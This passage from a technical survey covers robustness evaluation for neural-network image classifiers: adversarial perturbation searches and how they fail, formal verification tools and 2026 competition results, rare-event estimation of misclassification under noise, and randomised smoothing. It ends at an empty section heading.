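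APGD is a projected gradient search that adapts its step size, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm search. DDN matches APGD's score in the L2 norm and takes about 40% as long. DeepFool is quick because it stops at its first success, but in the L-infinity norm even the one-step method does better when it can try several radii. A study that measured robustness with DeepFool may therefore have overestimated it considerably.

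Most of the best searches rescale the gradient, so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and shorten their steps over time.

No implementation scored 100, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image is better than relying on one. The result is still only an upper limit on the smallest change that alters the classification. The benchmark's "optimum" is the best result that the tested searches found together, so comparing against it would not reveal a weakness they all share.

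### How searches fail

A search can stop too early. In the example with radius 0.6, one step leaves the margin at 0.180, and an analyst who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network withstands changes of that size. A software library's default settings can also cause this. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD's score for the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) fell from 91 to 26 in one library, which by default restarted the search five times at each radius and so ran out of passes before trying smaller radii. An analyst can check for this by doubling the number of steps until the perturbations stop getting smaller.

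Gradients can also be uninformative. On the toy network with rounded pixels from the previous section, whose gradient is almost always zero, projected gradient search stays where it is and DeepFool divides by zero. But changing every pixel of the usual image by 0.051, up or down at random, alters the classification a quarter of the time. One useful check is therefore to compare a gradient search with random changes at the same radius. If the search succeeds less often, it is not working. Another check is to remove the limit on the size of the change. The search should then always succeed, because it could replace the image entirely. In AttackBench, one minimum-norm search succeeded on only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images even without a limit.

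The choice of loss function can also stall a search. Many searches increase the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, instead of lowering the margin. With two classes, the size of the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times that of the margin gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class. Multiplying the toy network's last layer by 1,000 raises the margin to 500 and makes 1 − p about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero and the search cannot move, although the minimal perturbation is still 0.0870.

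On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 36 in the L2 norm and 39 in the L-infinity norm, while another library's version scored 96 and 97. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy, while the other version used a ratio of logit differences, in which the scale of the logits cancels. Multiplying all the logits by a constant and rerunning the search tests for sensitivity to scale, because the answer should stay the same.

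A search guided by a loss can also overshoot the boundary. In *Analyzing the Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks against Image Degradation*, Habibi Aghdam, Jahani Heravi and Puig argued that the objective used by Szegedy and colleagues keeps rewarding a more confident mistake after the image has crossed the boundary, which can make the perturbation larger than necessary. They proposed an objective that favours points just past the boundary and minimised it with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. Their criticism applies mainly when the balance between perturbation size and loss is fixed, but Szegedy and colleagues tuned it for each image. Bisecting the line back to the original image, as in the DeepFool example, shows how far a search has overshot.

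A search can pass all these checks and still miss a change that alters the classification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 artificial problems, some of which contain counterexamples designed to be hard for projected gradient search to find. A baseline tool that relies on this search found none of them, while the competition's winning tool found 45.

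### Proving that no smaller change exists

Formal verification tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every perturbation of size ε or less. The largest ε for which the proof succeeds is a lower limit on the minimal perturbation. If it meets the upper limit from a search, the minimal perturbation is known exactly. (Classifying many noisy copies of an image gives another kind of lower limit, which a later section covers.)

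Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wrote the problem as a list of constraints. Each ReLU is in one of two states. Either its pre-activation is at most zero and it outputs zero, or its pre-activation is at least zero and it outputs that value unchanged. Solving for all the states at once is usually intractable, so they fixed every ReLU in the state it has at the original image. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. They also added constraints only when a trial solution violated them, which cut the time per image on LeNet from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

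The linear program searches only the region where no ReLU switches on or off, so it gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. At the toy image (1, 0.4, 1) it returns an L-infinity distance of 0.6, which is further from the true 0.378 than DeepFool's 0.533. On LeNet, however, it found misclassified points within 20 grey levels (on the 0–255 scale) for 7.15% of test images, compared with 1.32% for the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues.

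Bastani and colleagues also showed why an analyst should not test a network with the search that helped train it. After two rounds of further training on the optimiser's adversarial examples, the optimiser found adversarial examples for only 0.99% of images, a quarter fewer than before. The linear program still found them for 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the optimiser's search.

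Mixed-integer programming keeps both choices for every ReLU. If y is the pre-activation, r the output, and l and u are known limits on y with l < 0 < u, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ y, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ y − l·(1 − a)

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces r = y, and a = 0 forces r = 0. The solver then minimises the size of δ subject to f ≤ 0. If it finishes, the answer is exact. If it runs out of time, it can still report the best perturbation found and a proven lower limit.

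*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) computes the exact distance geometrically. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides and is linear inside each one. The algorithm raises a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary until the two are equal. For example, the wall nearest to the input (1, 0.4, 1) is the plane where the second ReLU switches on. It is at an L2 distance of 0.089, and no misclassified point is closer than that. In the region beyond this wall, the nearest point of the decision boundary is 0.592 from the input. Every unexplored region is farther away, so 0.592 is the minimum. Like other exact methods, the algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

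### Bound propagation and branching

Bound propagation is faster because it does not solve the problem exactly. It computes bounds on the activations layer by layer, ending with a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, it proves that the classification stays the same for every input in the region being checked.

The simplest version uses intervals. If each pixel can change by at most ε, each pre-activation of the toy network can change by at most 3ε. For the second toy network from earlier, with margin 2·ReLU(y1) + 1.2·ReLU(y2) − 3.3, intervals give a margin of at least 0.5 − 9.6ε at (1, 1, 0.5), which proves robustness up to ε = 0.052. This bound is loose because raising the pixel x2 lowers y1 and raises y2, so y1 and y2 cannot both take their lowest values at once. Linear bound propagation accounts for this by writing each bound as a linear formula in the pixels. If δi is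 the change in pixel xi, the margin changes by 4δ1 + 0.4δ2 − 1.2δ3, which is never below −5.6ε, so the proof extends to ε = 0.089, the exact size of the smallest change that alters the classification.

If a ReLU might be on or off, the method approximates it by enclosing it between two straight lines, which keeps the limits linear. Any line a·y with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, and the line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range lies on or above it over that range.

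At (1, 0.2, 0.3), the second toy network has y2 = 0.1 and a margin of 0.42. An L-infinity radius of 0.078 leaves the sign of y2 undecided. With y2 itself as the lower line for the ReLU, the margin is at least 0.42 − 5.6 × 0.078 = −0.017, which is too low to prove the network robust. Branching treats y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 0 as separate problems. In each, the ReLU is linear and the smallest margin is 0.01, so the network is robust at this radius. Changing the slope of the lower line from 1 to 5/6 gives the same bound of 0.01 without branching. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes and branches on ReLUs that remain undecided. In a large network, each split can double the number of cases.

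Set-based methods compute a region that contains every possible output and check whether it includes a misclassification. Many of them use zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. The pre-activations of the toy network at (1, 1, 0.5) form the zonotope

(1, 1.5) + ε·[w1·(2, 0) + w2·(−1, 2) + w3·(0, −1)].

The weight w2 affects both entries, so the zonotope preserves the dependence that intervals lose.

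Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, use hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the weights on the generator vectors can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations connect the weights. These sets can represent both states of a ReLU exactly. Zhang and Xu rewrite each convolution and pooling layer as a fully connected one, then reduce the number of neurons while bounding the resulting error. Reducing the network less makes the output region tighter but takes more computation, and with no reduction the region is exact.

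### What can be verified now

The 2026 competition gives a good picture of what verification tools can handle. α,β-CROWN won, just ahead of Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent. These are α,β-CROWN's results on the main image-classification CNNs:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
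| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binarised networks for traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a problem is, so VGG16's size alone doesn't make its result the most impressive. Some of the 18 VGG16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 values. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems had a limit of 100 seconds each. Their networks were trained with bound propagation, which makes proofs easier, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of problems, had removed the images that basic bound propagation could already verify. These shares should therefore not be taken as typical of ordinary trained CNNs.

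The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

Undecided cases limit comparisons between networks. In preparing a set of hard problems, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six seven-layer CNNs trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images each and up to 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for four of them:

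| Network and L-infinity radius | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At a perturbation size of 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network is robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, and the wide network on between 60.3% and 74.6%. The standard network is proven robust on more images, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust.

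## Estimating small probabilities of misclassification under noise

A verification tool that finds a counterexample shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but not how likely noise is to produce it. The tool gives the same answer for a network that fails on one noisy image in ten and for one that fails on one in a billion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed estimating p = P(f(x + δ) ≤ 0), the probability that the network misclassifies input x under noise δ. Later work, such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), uses 1 − p, the probabilistic robustness.

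### The distribution is part of the definition

The value of p depends on how δ is distributed. In the toy network, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel causes a failure with probability 0.192. Brightness noise with the same distribution on each pixel shifts all three pixels together, and the margin then has a standard deviation of only 0.1, as calculated earlier. A failure now requires a draw at least five standard deviations below the mean, which has probability 0.0000003.

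The definition of probabilistic robustness in *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the distribution of the perturbations as well as a limit on their size. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, show how much the distribution matters for a trained CNN, a ResNet-18 that classified 90.7% of clean images of colorectal tissue correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation but only 40.2% under motion blur.

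Analysts often don't know the real noise distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimate for such cases. The tail is especially hard to know and can matter a great deal. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) compares six noise distributions on a small digit classifier. The probability of a correct answer was at its ceiling for several of them, so it did not distinguish between those. The average margin over the worst 20% of cases was negative only for the t-distribution, which has heavy tails.

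### Why plain sampling runs out

If a network misclassifies noisy copies of an image with probability p, estimating p from n copies gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(p·n). Reducing this error to 10% takes n = 100/p runs, or 100 million when p is one in a million. All but about 100 of those runs end in a correct classification and add little information. By the 3/n limit given earlier, even showing that p is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure for each image.

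### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multilevel splitting, whose basic idea dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission. It reaches a rare event through a series of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N perturbations from the noise distribution and compute the margin for each.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of them, usually a tenth, fall at or below. If this threshold would be negative, use zero.
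3. Discard the perturbations above the threshold and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy M times with a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each depends only on the current position. Reject any step that takes the margin back above the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

The estimate of p is the product of the shares that passed each threshold, because the chance of passing two thresholds is the chance of passing the first times the chance of passing the second given the first.

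The moves in step 4 must preserve the noise distribution. For zero-mean Gaussian noise, a simple choice is to replace δ with (δ + s·ξ)/√(1 + s²), where ξ is a fresh draw of the noise and s sets the step size. The result has the same variance as δ. A larger s moves the perturbation further but leads to more rejections.

In the toy network, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.0183 gives a failure probability of almost exactly one in a million. The ideal thresholds are:

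| Level | Margin at or below | Share of the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

If the perturbations at each level were independent, each level would add 9/N to the squared relative error. Six levels would add 54/N, so N = 5,400 perturbations per level would be enough for a relative error of 10%. That is 32,400 perturbations in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

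The moves make the actual number of runs much higher. Webb and colleagues used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, so the five rounds of moves between six levels take 50 million runs. For a probability of one in a million, plain sampling would need less than four times as many runs for the same accuracy. But for one in a trillion, splitting with these settings takes about 110 million runs, while plain sampling would take nearly 100 trillion.

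If the network never fails, the threshold never reaches zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero.

### How well it agreed with plain sampling

Their first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already settled all 500 properties they checked, finding counterexamples to 172. Splitting found a counterexample to each of these, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples per property. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and about 3 minutes with plain sampling.

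On image classifiers, they compared the two methods at noise levels where failures were common enough for plain sampling:

- For fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, plain sampling used 5 billion samples. On MNIST, splitting was acceptably accurate with M = 250 and highly accurate with M = 1,000. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many inputs and needed more moves.
- For a DenseNet, a CNN with about two million parameters, memory limited N to 300. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling, which took about an hour for 5 million samples.

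These comparisons cannot check the smallest estimates, because plain sampling cannot estimate probabilities that small. In another experiment with a CNN for MNIST, Webb and colleagues set the minimum probability at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

### A test with a stated error rate

Often an analyst only needs to know whether p is below some critical value. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) builds a test for this from Last Particle, a variant of splitting. At each level, Last Particle discards only the perturbation furthest from failure, rather than nine tenths of them, and replaces it with a copy of another, moved t times. Each replacement multiplies the estimate of p by 1 − 1/N.

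If every replacement is equivalent to an independent draw from below the threshold, the number of replacements before a failure appears follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p), where p is the network's failure probability. Suppose the critical value of p is 10⁻¹⁰ and N = 2. At this value, a failure appears after 46 replacements on average, and the chance of making 64 replacements without a failure is less than 1%. The test accepts the network if 64 replacements pass without a failure, so it has at most a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a network with p ≥ 10⁻¹⁰.

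Two perturbations are enough for this test, but not for a usable estimate of p. With N = 2, each replacement halves the estimate, so a typical run on that network gives 2⁻⁴⁶ (about 10⁻¹⁴), which is roughly 7,000 times too low. The average over many runs is still correct because a few runs give much higher values. The test is also strict, since a network with p = 10⁻¹⁴ passes only about half the time.

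Tit and colleagues applied the test to 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, with a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵ and t = 20. Under uniform noise of up to ±0.02, ResNet50 passed on 81% of images, with an average of 1,537 runs per image. At ±0.06 it passed on 59%, with 1,160 runs. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs per image to support the same claim.

An experiment on MNIST compared the test, using a critical value of 10⁻³⁵, with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that can prove robustness but misses some cases where the network is robust.

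| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust by DeepPoly | Passed the Last Particle test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The images in the gap between the two columns may be fully robust, or they may have failures too rare for the test to find.

In a comparison on 225 cases involving aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the test accepted nine for which a complete verification tool had rejected the property. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to the critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰ not being low enough, which is hard to believe. The networks have five inputs, so a cube-shaped region with that probability would span only a ten-billionth of each input's range, which is finer than 32-bit numbers can resolve. It seems more likely that the moves failed to reach the counterexamples, or that the counterexamples lie on a boundary with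 no volume. The test made the same decisions in all ten repetitions, so repeating it would not have exposed the problem.

### Moves guided by gradients

Random moves rarely lead towards a failure when there are thousands of pixels. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the margin's gradient to guide the moves. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth weight, exp(−β·max(f, 0)), where f is the margin. At β = 0 every perturbation counts equally. As β grows, perturbations with a positive margin count for less, until only failures remain. Each move combines a step that tends to lower the margin with a random one, and an acceptance rule keeps the distribution correct.

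The first experiment used a linear model with known failure probabilities and ran each method 200 times per setting. When the failure probability was 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods were somewhat more accurate than random moves for the same amount of computation, but the gap vanished with larger compute budgets. At 10⁻¹², the gradient methods were clearly better even with large budgets.

On a fully connected MNIST network, Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 moves per perturbation at each level to match the average estimate that the gradient method gave with 10. With fewer moves, its estimates were far too low. The gradient method's saving in computation is less than 50-fold, because one guided move can include several gradient steps and each gradient takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. On a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters, Webb and colleagues' method returned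 zero at every setting, while the gradient methods gave a positive probability. That experiment used a single photograph, and the true probability is unknown.

### Bounds without sampling

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids the need for rare samples. It uses bound propagation to enclose the margin between two linear functions of the pixels. If the lower function is positive, so is the margin, and the probability that a linear function of random noise is positive is much easier to calculate or bound than the same probability for the margin itself.

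Let μ be the lower function's value at the clean image and A its vector of coefficients. If the noise is independent across pixels, symmetric and never larger than ε, then for a positive μ and a single rival class

p ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²·‖A‖₂²)).

With several rival classes, the sum of their bounds is a bound on p. For the toy network at ε = 0.06, the formula gives 0.35, while the true value is 0.0004. The formula works better with many pixels, because independent noise then mostly cancels. With 784 equal coefficients, it guarantees a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 at a noise range 6.5 times the worst-case limit, if the linear bound stays the same.

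In experiments, Weng and colleagues certified ranges about 1.8 and 3.5 times as large as those from two worst-case methods, CROWN and CNN-Cert. The gain is limited partly because the linear functions must hold over the whole noise range and become looser as it grows. Weng and colleagues report these results with "99.99% confidence", which here means a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, tighten such bounds by branching on ReLUs, as α,β-CROWN does. They bound the probability of a correct answer in each branch and add up the bounds. With unlimited time, this method determines whether a ReLU network's probability of a correct answer is above or below the threshold being tested, unless the two are exactly equal. With two minutes per problem, their better version solved 70% of problems for a CIFAR-10 CNN with four hidden layers of 16 channels,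 compared with 17% for their own implementation of PROVEN. With 32 channels, the figures were 33% and 3%.

They asked only whether the network is correct with probability at least 95%, which is far from a rare-event problem. With plain sampling, 180 runs without a failure are enough to establish this with 99.99% confidence. They also estimate the probabilities of the cases by sampling, so if failures were much rarer, some of the difficulty of estimating small probabilities would return.

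### A learned distance to failure

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) change the score that splitting uses to rank perturbations. They train a second network to map images to vectors that separate failures from correct classifications, and score each perturbation by its closeness to known failures. On 100 MNIST images, a million plain samples per image gave an average failure rate of 0.00403. Five versions of their method gave estimates between 0.00402 and 0.00403, using about 660,000 to 715,000 runs. Traditional splitting gave an estimate of 0.0096, using about 447,000 runs.

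This is also a weak test for rare events, since at a rate of 0.004 plain sampling reaches a 10% error with about 25,000 runs. Their method also needs labelled failures in advance, which are hard to collect when failures are truly rare. Wang and colleagues attribute the traditional method's overestimate to a badly set threshold, so the comparison provides little evidence about splitting with the threshold at a margin of zero.

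They also prove that, whenever the algorithm stops, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is a probability). At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value. A limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value would be more useful for safety, because an estimate that is too low makes a network look safer than it is.

### When no failure turns up

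Splitting can return zero for a network that does fail. One cause is poor mixing, meaning that the moves are too short or too often rejected to explore the region below the threshold. In the toy example with 10,000 initial perturbations, the lowest margin would be around 0.11, and copies that never moved could not get below it. If the copies move only a little, the threshold falls in steps that are too small, so the algorithm multiplies by 0.1 too many times and underestimates the failure probability.

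Another cause is a failure region that none of the sampled perturbations leads to. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the perturbations below the first threshold lies on a path to failure, and that the moves cannot reach such a path from the others. Of the 300 initial perturbations used for the DenseNet, only about 30 fall below the first threshold, so there is a 97% chance that none of them lies on a path to failure.

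Importance sampling, another standard method for rare events, has the same weakness. It draws noise centred on a likely failure and weights each result to correct for this. In the toy network, centring the noise on the nearest misclassified point gives a relative error of 10% with about 540 runs instead of 100 million. But every important failure region needs its own centre, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports a "huge" number of such points for an MNIST network with just two layers of 20 units.

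A good check for poor mixing is to double the number of moves until the estimate stops rising. Starting with noise strong enough for plain sampling and then weakening it shows where the estimates begin to drift. A gradient search for a misclassified point is also worth running, because if the point lies in a misclassified region of nonzero volume, an estimate of zero is wrong.

A tiny failure probability, even when estimated correctly, does not protect a network against someone who chooses the perturbation. Under uniform noise of up to ±0.056 per pixel, the toy network fails about once in two million draws, but a single gradient step finds a failure within the same range. Webb and colleagues recommend their measure for errors that arise by chance, and suggest that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

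## How robustness to random noise and to worst-case changes are related

Random noise rarely causes the failures that a single gradient step can cause, and this gap grows with the number of pixels. Geometry explains most of the gap. If a network's margin is close to linear, one formula converts robustness to noise into robustness to worst-case changes. Real CNNs follow this formula surprisingly well, with some important exceptions.

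### The square-root effect

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared robustness to random noise and to worst-case changes for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the comparison to curved decision boundaries.

The linear case takes a few lines. Suppose the margin at an image is f and its gradient is g everywhere. The nearest misclassified point lies straight down the gradient, at distance r = f/‖g‖₂. A step of length t at an angle θ to that direction lowers the margin by t·‖g‖₂·cos θ, so it reaches the boundary when

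t = r / cos θ.

For a random direction in a space of n inputs, cos θ behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size 1/√n, and t is typically around r√n. (If cos θ is negative, the step leads away from the boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues count the opposite step instead.) For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388.

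The length of random noise needed to change a classification depends on the chosen failure rate. Let r be the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, and n the number of input pixels. When n is large, random noise of length r√n changes the classification about 16% of the time, and noise of length 0.43·r√n does so 1% of the time. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel has a length close to σ√n, so the failure rate reaches 16% when σ = r, where the noise on each pixel is about as large as the entire minimal perturbation.

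Fawzi and colleagues also studied perturbations that are partly random and partly worst-case. They draw a random subspace of m dimensions and look for the smallest harmful perturbation inside it. For a linear classifier, its length is about r·√(n/m), where n is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest harmful perturbation in the full space. If the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, the length is therefore only about ten times r.

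### What curvature does to the result

A random step travels a long way almost parallel to the boundary, so the boundary can curve significantly over that distance. If its radius of curvature is R, the boundary departs from a flat surface by about n·r²/(2R) over a distance of r√n. This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than n·r/2.

The formal condition has the same shape. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature κ by fitting balls on either side of the boundary between two classes. κ is one over the radius of the largest ball that fits at the most sharply bent point. They require

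κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/n)

for every class whose boundary is near enough to matter. The length within the subspace is then between 0.875 and 1.45 times r·√(n/m), apart from further factors that approach 1 as m grows. The constant ζ depends on m and on how often the bound may fail. At a setting of 5%, ζ is about 1.1 for a random 1% of a photograph's dimensions, and the radius of curvature must be at least 550 times the minimal perturbation. For a single random direction, ζ is over 1,000 and the required radius is about 800 million times the minimal perturbation.

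The proof also assumes a smooth boundary. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where no ball fits on one side, so κ is infinite. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to most networks in use, so the measurements matter more as evidence.

Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images per network and divided the length they found in random subspaces by the predicted length, r·√(n/m). When m was 1% of n, the average ratio was close to 1: 1.05 for a LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for a LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for both VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. The standard deviation across images was 0.34 for the MNIST network but only 0.08 for VGG-19. They used a search similar to DeepFool to find both the subspace length and r, so its tendency to overestimate partly cancels in the ratio.

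The table of results goes no lower than 1% of the dimensions. The theory requires by far the flattest boundary for single random directions, but for that case the paper has only an example image and some two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in these slices look nearly flat except where those of different classes meet, though they can also bend in directions the slices don't show.

Non-random subspaces can also behave this way. In one demonstration, the allowed perturbations were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with about 228 times fewer dimensions than the image. An imperceptible combination changed the predicted class to "pineapple". *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, rounding errors and correlated Gaussian noise, and reports that the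 bounds accurately predict the robustness of deep image classifiers.

### From an error rate to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the same geometry in the other direction. If a linear classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, where μ is below one half, its nearest error lies at distance

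d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The toy network's failure rate of 0.192 at σ = 0.1 gives d = 0.087, the true distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives 0.23. The noisy copies themselves are about 5.54 away from the clean image, over 20 times as far. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation. A classifier that makes occasional mistakes in noise should have mistakes very close by.

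To test this on CNNs, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassifies 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used projected gradient search to look for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for a CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-case changes. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction. The network trained on worst-case changes deviated most, and its errors were farther away than its noise results predicted. The search can miss nearer errors, so the measured distances are upper limits.

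Distances predicted from error rates in noise can be far off for individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", so the predicted distance to a poodle error was 0.246. A search for poodle errors found one at 0.189, but an unrestricted search found an error of another class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted poodle distance.

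Ford and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds without assumptions about the network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all error regions that noise hits with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest share of noisy copies within any given distance of it. If the error rate is μ, at least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

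The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. A CIFAR-10 classifier might be wrong only at points more than 5.71 away from a certain image. Noise with σ = 0.1 would then move the image into the error region about 1% of the time, and a typical noisy copy would be 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image, however, would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the linear prediction. Conversely, a tiny region of errors right beside the image would hardly affect the error rate in noise, so the linear formula would greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

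MNIST is an exception. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known network trained on worst-case L-infinity changes. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When pepper noise blackened pixels with probability 0.2, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4% respectively. The first network probably did worse because it had learned to threshold its input, turning each pixel roughly into black or white. This removes small changes completely but amplifies any change that crosses the threshold.

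On colour images, the two kinds of robustness are linked closely enough that testing a claimed defence on noise is a useful check. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and random resizing, which other researchers had already shown only mask gradients. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given reason to doubt them.

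### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns success under noise into a guarantee by changing the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier returns whichever class the original network gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. If that class has probability p, greater than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

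σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof again uses a half-space. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them cross into the region where the network gives another answer. Among all regions with the same initial probability, 1 − p, a half-space that δ points straight into gains probability fastest. Even for that half-space, the image must move a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) before the probability reaches one half.

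In the toy network, p = 0.808 at σ = 0.1, which gives a radius of 0.087. This equals the true distance because the margin is almost linear at this noise level. In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. With 808 successes in 1,000 noisy copies, the one-sided 95% lower limit on p is about 0.786, which reduces the certified radius to 0.079.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed network, not the original. For example, the version of the toy network that rounds its pixels to the nearest 0.1 fails on 21.6% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, so smoothing it gives a network that withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.079. But without smoothing, a perturbation of length 0.071 makes the rounded network fail.

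The number of samples also limits the certified radius. With 1,000 noisy copies and no failures, the radius is at most 2.75σ at 95% confidence, and 100,000 copies raise this limit only to about 4σ. Larger radii therefore need stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a CNN with skip connections and many channels, on noisy CIFAR-10 images. It classified 90.4% of noisy test images correctly at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25.

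Certified radii are still small in 2026. Even Hu and colleagues' networks with small Lipschitz constants certify fewer than a quarter of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1. The guarantees for these networks hold with certainty, cover the network itself and need no sampling. Smoothing works with any network, but it needs many runs per image and its guarantees hold only at a chosen confidence level.

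### Training for one kind of robustness and testing the other

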